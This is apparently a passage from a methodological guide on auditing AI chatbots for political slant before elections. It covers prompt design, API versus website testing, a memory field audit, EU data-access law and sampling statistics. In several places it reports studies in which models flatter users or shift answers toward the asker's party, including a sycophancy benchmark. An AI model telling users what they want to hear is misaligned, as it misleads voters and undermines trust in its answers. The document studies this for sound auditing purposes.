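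When the questions had no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three tests. On the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, they were closer to Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated these 500 questions and the other two tests with an introductory sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They collected 30,990 responses altogether.

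After the conservative introduction, all six models were closer to Republicans on most of the questions. They were closer to Democrats on only 14 to 43 percent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the models were closer to Democrats on 85 to 93 percent, a rise of only 10 to 17 points. Measured by average distance, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

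All six models moved further to the right than to the left, so the direction of the asymmetry is well supported. The ratio of eight is much less certain. It compares a shift of 0.081 with one of 0.010, and a small change in the second number would change the ratio a lot. A statistical model in the same paper gives a ratio of about 13, and the mean leftward shift disappeared when the researchers averaged four runs.

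Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models accommodate the asker, shifting their answers toward what the asker seems to want, even when the asker gives no identity. To test this, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on each of the 30 most partisan questions. The models named the answer Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time when the asker gave no introduction, 87 percent for the self-declared progressive and 19 percent for the self-declared conservative. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker, and 94 percent of the 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. On this reading, the models lean left in tests partly because they respond as if the asker is an academic who expects left-wing answers.

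Some of the paper's results make that last step doubtful. The models placed the unidentified asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. The researchers also introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree with a postal survey. If the models had leaned left mainly to please an academic, they should have leaned much less for the retiree. Introducing the asker as a retiree increased the distance from Democrats by only 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative on the same questions.

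The asymmetry may instead be a ceiling effect, because the models had little room to move further left. They already sided with Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions, so the share could rise by about 26 points but fall by about 74. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the progressive introduction moved the models about 58 percent of the way to the upper limit, and the conservative one moved them about 61 percent of the way to the lower limit. By this rough calculation, the two shifts are nearly equal relative to the room available. The distance measure has a similar limit. In the worked example, no single answer could be closer to the Democrats than 0.17, so a model that already strongly agreed could not move any closer.

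Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and moved left the least for the progressive one (−0.79). They take this as evidence that models accommodate their users and don't resist conservative ones. But they acknowledge that a ceiling would produce both correlations, so the figures can't show that the models took the unidentified asker for a progressive.

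Some of the shift may also come from chatbots following what looks like an instruction. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican, and the researchers accept that this probably contributed. They also tried introducing the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the progressive Center for American Progress. These introductions are harder to mistake for an instruction, and they produced the same pattern with smaller shifts.

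The study shows that the same model can look left-wing or right-wing depending on one sentence about the asker. A score from a test that doesn't identify the asker is therefore a poor guide to the answers a declared Republican would get. The researchers recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting the change in score alongside the default score.

### Forced choices

Asking a chatbot whom to vote for avoids the criticism that a questionnaire is too remote from an election. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, did this two weeks before the midterms and published the results as *Ask a Model to Take a Side*, along with every answer and its code.

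On 21 October 2026, Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, through their APIs and with web search on, whom to vote for in each of 479 races for Congress or governor. It asked each model three times per race. In the prompt, Convovo named the race but not the candidates, and told the model to name one person and not to hedge or list both sides without deciding.

*AI也有政黨傾向？* (Yam News, 2026), which used Convovo's data, reports that among answers naming a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time (1,082 of 1,111) and Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time (952 of 1,038). Each model answered 1,437 times in all, and GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. As a share of all answers, GPT chose Democrats 75 percent of the time and Grok chose Republicans 66 percent of the time.

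It is hard to say what an unslanted model would do under these instructions. It might choose each party half the time, follow the majority in each district or always refuse. But in the same races, the Democratic share was 97 percent for GPT and 8 percent for Grok, so at least one of them was more than 40 points from whatever share one considers fair. The local electorate doesn't explain the choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

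A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model that rated every Democrat at 51 out of 100 and every Republican at 49 would choose the Democrat every time, and so would one that rated them 90 and 10. Yet the first model might describe candidates from both parties almost equally favorably when a voter asked about their policies. A forced-choice result therefore can't show how one-sided a model's ordinary answers are.

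It also can't measure how often voters receive recommendations. OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested a developer API "with a prompt explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that the API doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The company is right about how common recommendations are. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright when users asked for voting advice. But the objection doesn't explain why the models favored Democrats, since the prompt demanded a choice without specifying a party. Parikh also said that simple prompts later got the apps to answer, and that their choices largely matched the earlier ones.

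Convovo's follow-up shows how a change of wording can complicate a comparison. In one version, the researchers switched search off and also supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Grok's refusals may have been caused by the missing search results or by the explicit party labels. A tester has to change only one of these at a time to separate their effects. Convovo also ran a version without search that kept the original wording, which is the right comparison for judging the effect of search.

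Parikh argues that the preferences could matter in less direct conversations, such as when a voter asks which issues are most important or who has the better position on a particular issue. That is plausible, but only a test that includes such questions can confirm it.

### Templates and realistic requests

Templates let a tester change the topic of a request and keep everything else the same. For IssueBench, published in 2026, Röttger and colleagues took thousands of sentence patterns from logs of real chats and filled the blanks with hundreds of policy issues, which produced millions of test requests. A judge model then placed each answer on a five-point scale between the two sides of the issue. These requests are much closer to real use than a questionnaire, but they all ask for help with writing.

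Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, extended the method to requests for information and opinions, but found that in most real messages the topic and the user's view are too intertwined for either to be replaced. Chalkidis therefore gave Claude Opus 4.8 real messages as examples and had it write 2,700 new ones about immigration, climate change, the adoption of AI and three international conflicts. For each topic, a third of the requests were neutral and a third favoured each side. Chalkidis also built 2,700 templated requests on the same plan for comparison.

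Three people and three language models then ranked sets of three requests, one real, one templated and one synthetic, by how likely a person was to have typed them. The human rankings averaged 1.25 for real requests, 1.26 for synthetic ones and 1.53 for templated ones, where 1 is the most realistic. The language models ranked the synthetic requests first (1.56), followed by the real ones (1.71) and the templated ones (2.26). The models agreed with one another much more than the people did. Because only three people took part and they often disagreed, their rankings are weak evidence that synthetic and real requests are equally convincing. Both groups ranked the templated requests last. The models' ability to spot templates matters because a model that detects a test may answer differently.

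Chalkidis then gave both sets to GPT 5.4 mini and had three judge models score the answers from −2, wholly on one side, to +2, wholly on the other. On climate change, a negative score meant that the answers favoured urgent action. When given neutral requests for information on that topic, the model scored −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with synthetic requests. A tester would have reported a strong lean with templates but a mild one with synthetic requests.

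The words that filled the blanks caused most of the difference. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. For the war in Ukraine, it was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". This phrase is accurate, but GPT 5.4 mini treated it as a criticism of Russia. Neutral requests to write something about the war produced a pro-Ukrainian score of 1.36 with templates and 0.02 with synthetic requests.

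Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, the answers to neutral requests were 0.48 points from the middle with templates and 0.07 with synthetic requests. Climate change and Ukraine account for 85 percent of this difference, while the two methods agreed closely on AI, so better phrases might remove much of the problem. The lower scores also aren't necessarily the correct ones, because a language model wrote the synthetic requests and Chalkidis didn't check whether they expressed their views as forcefully as the templates did. The comparison shows that the choice of method can change the result, so a tester should check supposedly neutral wording before blaming the chatbot.

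Chalkidis also found accommodation, but on immigration it ran in the opposite direction from the shift that Törnberg and Schimmel measured. With synthetic requests for information, GPT 5.4 mini scored −0.78 for users who favoured immigration, −0.04 for users who wanted to restrict it and −0.02 for neutral users, so it moved toward the pro-immigration users and hardly at all toward those who wanted restrictions. Both results can be right, because the studies used different models, and the askers in one stated their party while those in the other only implied a view. GPT 5.4 mini also started near the middle on immigration, so it had room to move either way, unlike the models in the earlier study. Accommodation may favour different sides in different formats, so testers need to measure it with the kinds of request that voters make.

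Real messages can supply test questions, but they cover political views and topics unevenly. In the chat logs that Chalkidis used, 44 requests for an opinion on immigration came from people who wanted less of it and 10 from people who wanted more. Only four messages concerned the recent conflict with Iran. A tester who used the logs unchanged would learn little about the rarer views and nothing about candidates who entered the race after the logs were collected. It is better to use real messages as examples for writing new ones, whether a person or a machine does the writing. Machine-written requests need careful checking, since some in Chalkidis's set referred to "the war" without making clear which one.

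### One question from draft to final wording

A tester can avoid most of these problems by developing each question in eight steps. The example uses the hypothetical Senate race in Ohio between Alder, the Democrat, and Brandt, the Republican.

**Listing what voters do.** The tester starts with the tasks people bring to chatbots, since these determine which questions matter. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) lists practical ones, such as how to register and where to vote. These are useful for testing accuracy but rarely have a political side. The Algorithms+Elections Project asked about Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news, which leave more room for slant. Press interviews add realistic details. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat choosing among 61 candidates for governor, who uploaded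 his ballot and asked Claude which candidates best matched his values. The tester adapts his request to the Senate race in a first draft: "My ballot for Senate has Alder and Brandt. Drug prices matter most to me and Big Pharma is robbing us. What's the case for Alder?"

**Writing the mirrored version.** The second version is identical except that it ends "What's the case for Brandt?" If the requests express a view, the two versions should do so equally strongly. Chalkidis had the generator express views by using loaded words, taking a disputed claim for granted, mentioning only one side's facts or citing a source associated with one side. If one user assumes a disputed claim and the other only asks about it, the pair isn't properly mirrored.

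**The tester also varies the asker's stated party.** Each of the two versions appears three times, for a total of six prompts: with no party, with "I usually vote Democratic" and with "I usually vote Republican". A fair chatbot should make as good a case for Alder to a Democrat as it makes for Brandt to a Republican. It should also give a Democrat who is curious about Brandt as good an answer as it gives a Republican who is curious about Alder. To measure accommodation, the tester keeps the candidate the same and compares the answers given to different askers.

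Tests in many countries need more than two party labels. Miyazaki and Hall studied a Japanese ballot with eleven parties, and gave the models invented voters who differed in gender, region, type of area and policy views. They collected 36,300 observations. A smaller test could use a few such profiles, as long as they include a plausible supporter of each large party.

**The tester rotates the order of the parties.** All six versions list Alder before Brandt. If the chatbot gives more attention to whoever comes first, the test will show a slant toward Democrats. So the tester adds a second set with Brandt first, which makes twelve versions. There are almost 40 million ways to order eleven parties, but the tester needs only eleven orders to put every party in every position once, moving the first name to the end of the list each time.

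**Review by partisans and local experts.** Reviewers from several parties read the questions before anyone has seen an answer. The Republican reviewer points out that "Big Pharma is robbing us" is a line from Alder's advertisements. Mirroring didn't expose the problem, because the phrase appears in all twelve versions and makes Alder's case easier to argue in each. The neutral phrases in Chalkidis's templates had a similar fault. The tester changes the line to "my prescriptions cost too much". A local election expert then notices that the same ballot includes a state senate race, so the tester changes "Senate" to "U.S. Senate".

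Reviewers can also read the versions in random order and mark which side, if any, each user seems to favour. Chalkidis asked annotators to do this, and they recognised the intended view much more reliably in synthetic requests than in templated ones. If several reviewers think a question meant to be neutral takes a side, it needs rewriting even if its writer disagrees.

**Checking translations.** *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) used 15 general questions and five adversarial ones per state, in English and Spanish. Translation can change the subject of a question without anyone noticing. In the example, the first Spanish draft renders "drug prices" with "drogas", which usually means illegal drugs. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates the draft back into English, which reveals the mistake. The corrected version uses "medicamentos".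 Without this check, the tester might have mistaken the translation error for worse treatment of Spanish speakers. There are now 24 versions.

The tester pilots the questions by putting every version to the chatbots a few times to check that the chatbots understand them. Several chatbots ask which state the voter lives in, so the tester adds Ohio to the questions. The tester has to set the rule for making changes before the pilot, and the rule should allow changes only to fix misunderstandings and technical faults. Dropping questions that got balanced answers will exaggerate slant, and dropping questions that got embarrassing answers will understate it. The pilot answers don't count toward the result.

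The tester saves the exact text of all 24 final versions with a date and changes nothing once the real test begins. One version reads: "My ballot for U.S. Senate in Ohio has Brandt and Alder. Drug prices matter most to me and my prescriptions cost too much. I usually vote Republican. What's the case for Alder?" The saved file also includes a rule for what to do if a candidate withdraws. If a new issue dominates the campaign, the tester puts questions about it in a separate set so that answers to the original questions remain comparable.

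## Reaching the chatbot that voters use

The tester now has to choose where to send the 24 saved versions of the question. ChatGPT alone can be tested through the API, the website that anybody can open, or any of millions of personal accounts with months of stored conversation. The same question can get a different answer from each. OpenAI relied on this when it objected that Convovo's forced-choice results came from the API. The strength of that objection depends on how much the answers differ.

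### Four routes to an answer

Testers reach chatbots in four ways. A program can send questions to the model through the API. It can also open the chatbot's website, type each question and save the reply, as Damião and colleagues did. People can do the same by hand from clean accounts (new ones with no earlier conversations). In a field audit, testers send the questions through the accounts of real users who have agreed to take part.

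| Route | Cost | What the tester controls | Closeness to what voters see |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Low: a program can ask thousands of questions in a day | Model version, system prompt and many settings | Lowest: the product's instructions, filters and memory may be missing |
| Automated browser | Moderate: somebody has to build the software and repair it when the website changes | Account, location and visible settings | Close to what a new user sees |
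| By hand from clean accounts | High in labour, low in equipment | The same, though people make copying mistakes | Close to what a new user sees |
| Real users' accounts | Highest: recruitment, consent and privacy protection | Questions and visible settings, but not the user's history | Highest |

*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) used both manual and automated methods around the European and American elections of 2024. One manual test, of Gemini and ChatGPT, used 100 queries, while an automated test of Copilot used 2,000. Testing longer conversations by hand takes even more labour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants copied messages between ChatGPT and a model playing the user. They did this for 28 conversations of 20 turns each, or 560 turns in all, and graded each reply as they went.

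An automated browser is faster, but not as fast as the API. Websites limit how many questions an account may ask and try to detect bots, so a Stanford research team asked no more than 150 questions in any three hours. At that rate, 6,000 questions take five days, and the news or the product may change in that time.

Some researchers invent users, a compromise between testing with clean accounts and with real ones. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with language models that played people of different political views. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used political personas to examine how ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions change its answers. Inventing users lets the tester control the chat history, which a field audit cannot do. But invented users can be caricatures, so the test may exaggerate how much a chatbot adapts its answers.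 An invented Republican who brings up politics in every conversation gives a chatbot far stronger clues than a real Republican whose history consists of recipes and spreadsheets.

### How far API results carry over

The Stanford team of Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the API and the website in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put identical questions to seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) by both routes. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard question sets for comparing models. Six cover general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the other three cover social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge. The six general benchmarks contain 28,659 questions, too many to put through a website repeatedly, so the researchers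 used a selection of 858 that preserves most of the information.

The researchers spent most of their effort ruling out uninteresting explanations for a difference. They opened new accounts, gave all of a company's accounts the same subscription and settings, and sent everything from one network. They asked each question in a fresh browser and a new chat, with memory off. They also switched off web search and other tools for ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search can't be switched off, so they told it not to search.

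Because a company might update the product between runs, the program waited until every session had the question ready, then submitted it by both routes within seconds. It repeated each question five times.

The models answered correctly 3.4 percentage points more often through the API than through the website, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. They were also more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent on the website. All seven systems did worse on the website on both measures.

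Results varied a lot around these averages. The difference in accuracy between the API and the website was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. The website did better in two of those 42, both involving GPT 5.3 Instant. The route could also change which model scored higher. On the social bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 percent to 91.5 percent) but lower on the website (90.8 percent to 93.9 percent).

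If testers could make the API behave like the website, they could test at low cost without worrying that voters see different answers. Wang and colleagues tried this with five of the systems by putting publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts in front of the API questions. The answers became about as inconsistent as those on the website, but the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight trials, and changing how long the model reasons made a significant difference in only one of eight.

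The experiment shows that a tester can't rebuild the product from the parts available outside the company. System prompts may still matter. The circulating copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers tried the other settings on only four models and two benchmarks. The API and the website may also run slightly different versions of a model under the same name, which outsiders can't check.

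Wang and colleagues did not measure political slant, so their 3.4 points is not an estimate of the error in an API test of it. A model can get more arithmetic wrong on the website and still treat both parties alike. Their sycophancy test comes closest to the subject. It uses posts from people asking whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, each paired with a version in which right and wrong are reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is telling people what they want to hear. Models did this for 21 percent of pairs through the API and 33 percent on the website. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 27 and 56 percent. GPT 5.3 Instant was the only system that sided with the writer less often on the website, and that difference could be due to chance.

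API tests may either understate or overstate how much a chatbot accommodates the user's politics. Kirgis and colleagues found differences in both directions when they tested how ChatGPT responds to people who voice delusions or conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and endorsing the delusion, through the API as in the chat product. For ChatGPT-5, the chat product was somewhat worse. OpenAI's documentation described both API versions as intended for evaluating the models in ChatGPT. Each comparison used 14 conversations through the API and 14 in the chat product, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. But because the direction changed between models, a standard correction to API results seems unlikely to work.

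OpenAI's objection to Convovo therefore has some merit, but API results are still evidence about the model, and a strong lean in the model is a good reason to look for one in the product. The tester can check by sending a sample of the paired prompts through the API and the website at the same time and scoring both sets of answers for slant. If the scores agree, the tester can run most of the test through the API. Otherwise, any published claim based on the API results has to be about the model alone.

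Election tests of chatbots should leave web search on, because most chatbot answers about this year's candidates depend on it. Wang and colleagues switched it off to isolate other causes, which suited their purpose. Their figures therefore leave out differences caused by search, which could matter more in an election than all the differences they measured.

### The Princeton field audit

Most voters' accounts have a history that clean accounts lack. The Princeton researchers had to use other people's accounts to find out whether that history changes political answers.

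Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited its 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology, feelings about both parties and intended vote, then installed a browser extension that sent prepared questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. The researchers did not give ChatGPT the participants' survey answers, although it could have inferred some of them from earlier conversations.

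Political scientists on the project chose the questions, including where the Ohio candidates stood on corporate corruption, how tariffs had affected the country, and what had happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron. Requests for voting advice named the issue the voter cared about most and asked whom to vote for. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. Software then removed further personal details.

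Every question was sent four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received the four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

The repeats are necessary because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. Suppose that two answers with memory off differ by 0.6 points on average, and that an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.7. A tester who asked once in each setting would attribute the full 0.7 to memory. Repeating the question with memory off shows that chance alone produces a gap of 0.6, so memory added 0.1. Recruiting more people wouldn't solve the problem. The size of a gap can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel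 out when averaged. The direction of a shift is easier to measure, since chance moves answers away from a user's party as often as toward it. For that result, the repeats only make the estimate more precise.

In the real data, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than repeated answers in the same setting did. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread, and 0.12 of one is roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory, answers shifted toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that the change favours the user's party (p < 0.05). A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a result this large less than one time in twenty.

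The 2 outright endorsements among the 576 voting-advice answers both came with memory on, but memory mostly changed what the answers emphasised. Algorithms+Elections Project also reported that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but it found no substantial change in sources or tone. Memory had the largest effect on answers to questions about the news.

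In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. In another, a Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs received an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and one rated 0 with it on. Both answers moved toward the user's party, but the Democrat's became more lopsided while the Republican's became more balanced. The researchers say that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but their statistic compares answers with each other and not with a neutral midpoint, so it shows that memory changes the slant but not whether it increases it.

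The examples are also far from typical. An average shift of 0.10 standard deviations is a little under 0.1 points, as could happen if one answer in twelve moved by a whole point and the others did not change. Readers would probably not notice a difference that small in a single answer.

The project calls the analysis preliminary and expects that the numbers may change. Algorithms+Elections Project republished the post on 18 November with the same figures, still labelled preliminary. Even final figures would describe only ChatGPT, over four days, among people willing to install a researcher's extension. The participants also didn't write the questions, so the test shows how ChatGPT would respond on their accounts but not what they would have asked it. Switching memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, since the model often still has access to the account holder's full name, approximate location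 and some usage details. The audit therefore measured the effect of memory, which may be only part of the effect of giving the model information about the user.

Testers who repeat the design should randomise the order of the four requests, because a political question asked with memory on could be stored in the memory and affect the next answer.

### Settings to fix or vary

Testers who use a chatbot's website must still make many choices about the account and the browser. These choices can each change the chatbot's answers, so testers should either hold each one constant or vary it on purpose.

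Changing the language of a question has produced some of the largest recorded differences in chatbot responses. Before the 2024 elections, Microsoft added a filter to Copilot that blocked questions about elections. Stanusch and colleagues asked Copilot the same 100 questions in ten languages, half about the European election and half about the American one. The filter blocked 93 percent of the European election questions in English but 23 percent in Greek. It blocked 96 percent of the American election questions in English but 20 percent in German. A tester who asked only in English would have reported that Copilot hardly discussed elections, while many Europeans were getting full answers. These figures describe Copilot as it was two years ago, but newer chatbots may also treat languages differently.

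The tester needs an internet address in the place where the voters live. Stanusch and colleagues used Dutch addresses to reproduce what a Dutch user would see. For the Senate race between Alder and Brandt, the tester needs an address in Ohio, even though the question already names the state, because the search results may depend on where the user seems to be. The answer to a question about "my ballot" that doesn't name the state would depend on location even more.

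Login status and subscription tier can determine which model answers. Testing without logging in, where a chatbot allows it, keeps account history out of the test but may reach a different model from the one subscribers get. Wang and colleagues used one paid plan per company, including a business plan for ChatGPT, and warn that users on other plans may see different gaps. A tester interested in ordinary voters should start with the free version. A chatbot that can see the account's name might also infer the user's sex or ethnic background. Using the same neutral name on every account, or varying the names deliberately, avoids an accidental pattern.

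Companies also run experiments that give some accounts a different version of the product without telling the users. Wang and colleagues therefore rotated their runs across several accounts, and found no significant differences between accounts. Rotation takes little extra work, and it guards against mistaking a difference between accounts for slant, which could happen if one account asked all the questions about Alder and another asked all those about Brandt.

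Testers should normally leave search at the product's default setting, since that is what most voters will have. A second run with search off can help locate the source of a slant, if everything else stays the same.

Testing every combination of settings soon requires a lot of requests. Two options each for location, subscription tier, search and memory make 16 combinations, so asking 24 versions of the question in each takes 384 requests before any repeats. Starting from one standard set-up and changing one setting at a time takes 120. The smaller test can miss effects that appear only in combination, such as memory mattering only when search is off. That is acceptable for most tests, and the tester can add a suspicious combination later.

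### What to record with every answer

A company that dislikes a result will ask how the tester obtained it, and by then the product may have changed. The record has to be complete on the day. For each answer, the tester should save:

- the exact text of the question, the label of its version, its language and any earlier messages in the conversation;
- the full answer as the user would see it, as text and as a screenshot, including refusals, error messages and answers that the chatbot withdrew halfway through;
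- the date and time, with the time zone;
- the route, the product and whether it was the website or the phone app, and the model name that appeared on screen or, for the API, the exact model identifier;
- the account used, its subscription tier, its age, the name on it and whether the user was logged in;
- the state of memory, custom instructions and any other personalisation, and for invented users the complete earlier conversations;
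- the location of the internet address, the browser, and the language settings of the browser and the account;
- whether search was available, whether the chatbot used it, and the sources it linked to, in order, with a saved copy of each page;
- for the API, the system prompt (or the fact that there was none), the available tools, and the settings for randomness and reasoning;
- the number of the attempt, the position of the question in the day's sequence, and the person or program that sent it.

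Testers should record failed attempts too. If an automated browser crashes more often on long answers, and questions about one candidate tend to get longer answers, leaving out the failed attempts will bias the comparison between candidates.

In a field audit, a complete record of a real user's account would include details of their private life, so the Princeton design kept only the answers to the political questions and let participants censor them. But if participants tend to hide passages that reveal their politics, the remaining text may understate the effect of memory. The tester should therefore record how much each participant removed, but not what they removed.

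### Terms of service and safe harbours

Companies sell API access for use by programs, but their consumer products have different rules. OpenAI's terms of use at the end of 2024, for example, prohibited users from automatically or programmatically extracting data or output. Wang and colleagues note that such terms may restrict browser automation even for research, and that researchers who repeat their work may face legal or practical barriers. They published their software anyway, with guidance on limiting the rate of questions, complying with terms and laws, and avoiding sensitive data.

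Companies can say that API results don't represent their products, while their terms discourage automated testing of those products, which is the most practical way to test them on a large scale. Researchers can avoid the restriction by entering questions by hand, but they can then ask far fewer. A browser extension running in a volunteer's account may fall under the same restriction, and both the volunteer and the researcher could lose their accounts.

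In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension collected political advertisements from consenting volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Chatbot testers who depend on a company's tolerance can likewise lose access in the middle of a campaign, whether or not the company's reasons are good.

A safe harbour would remove some of this risk. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI research, with legal and technical parts. Under the legal part, companies would commit not to take legal action against researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Under the technical part, companies would protect those researchers from account suspensions. The main objection is that people with bad intentions could claim to be researchers. To address this, protection would depend on conduct, such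 as responsible disclosure and respect for privacy, and somebody other than the company would help decide who qualifies.

If researchers have to register their accounts in advance to qualify for protection, the company knows which accounts to treat well. A better arrangement for election tests would protect accounts afterwards, once the tester shows that the work followed the rules. Until companies offer this, testers should get legal advice before automating a consumer product, save a dated copy of the terms, and have a smaller manual test ready in case they lose their accounts.

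### Access under European law

The European Union has gone further and given some researchers a legal right to access data. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This was the first time the Commission had classified an AI chatbot this way, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

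OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties do not yet apply in early December 2026. They include assessing and reducing risks to elections. The company will also need annual audits by outside firms that it selects itself (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The provisions on data matter more to independent testers.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two kinds of access. One, under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks, including effects on elections, and the company's measures against them. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* adds that a national coordinator for the Act has to approve the researchers. AlgorithmWatch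 already uses this kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. To study political slant, a researcher might ask how often ChatGPT refuses political questions in each language, or request a dated list of changes to its system prompt. No one has yet tested whether OpenAI would have to hand over exactly those things.

Article 40(12) gives unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. On a social network, that means posts that already exist. Most chatbot answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and then only that person can see them, so it is unclear whether this right would let a tester question ChatGPT with an automated browser, which is the permission testers need most.

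The scope of the designation is also uncertain. It rests on ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI says has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They think there is a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a system related to search, which would bring it into the risk assessment, but the Commission has not decided whether to do so. If ChatGPT compares two parties for a voter without searching the web, researchers may have weaker rights to data about that answer than if it had searched.

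If the Act covers other chatbots, it does so through the services that contain them. Stanusch and colleagues conclude that it covers Copilot as part of Bing, which the Commission designated in 2023. Gemini's status is less clear because it has its own web address, although the Commission included Google when it asked companies in 2024 about the electoral risks of generative AI. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission has also suggested the Act could cover large AI models that form part of a designated service. That reasoning fits Grok, which is built into the social network X, and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) notes that Grok was already under investigation. A standalone chatbot, such as Claude, would have to reach the threshold of 45 million users itself.

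Getting data through a legal right also takes time. In October 2025, more than a year and a half after the Act came fully into force, the Commission was still pursuing four platforms over researchers' access, according to EU Reporter (2025). A team that hopes to use the Act for a 2027 election should apply months ahead and plan a test that works without the company's data. It should keep running that test even if the data arrives, since Wang and colleagues cite research on social media in which the data that platforms supplied did not faithfully match what users saw.

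## How many questions and how many repeats

Suppose a tester asks ChatGPT about Alder's and Brandt's plans for drug prices, and the answer favours Alder. ChatGPT may not favour Alder if asked again a minute later, which the tester can check by repeating the question. Or it may favour Alder on drug prices but Brandt on immigration, so that this one question makes it look Democratic. The tester can find that out only by asking about other issues. Few testers can collect unlimited answers, so they have to decide how many questions to ask and how many times to repeat each one.

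### Two sources of chance

Take a score from −3 (favours the Democrat) to +3 (favours the Republican), as in the Princeton audit. Each question has a long-run average, the mean score the tester would get by asking it endlessly. These averages differ between questions, with a standard deviation of a. Repeated answers to a single question scatter around that question's average, with a standard deviation of b. If the tester asks n questions k times each, the variance of the overall mean is

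Var(mean) = a²/n + b²/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Adding questions shrinks both terms of the variance, while adding repeats shrinks only the second.

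Let a be 1.0 and b be 0.8, and suppose the tester can collect 500 answers. With 100 questions asked 5 times each, the variance is 1/100 + 0.64/500, or 0.01128, and the standard error is 0.106. With 500 questions asked once each, the variance is 1/500 + 0.64/500, or 0.00328, and the standard error is 0.057. The second test is nearly twice as precise with the same number of answers. Even unlimited repeats of the 100 questions would only reduce the standard error to 0.100.

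Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar effect on a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget first on new questions and then on new wordings.

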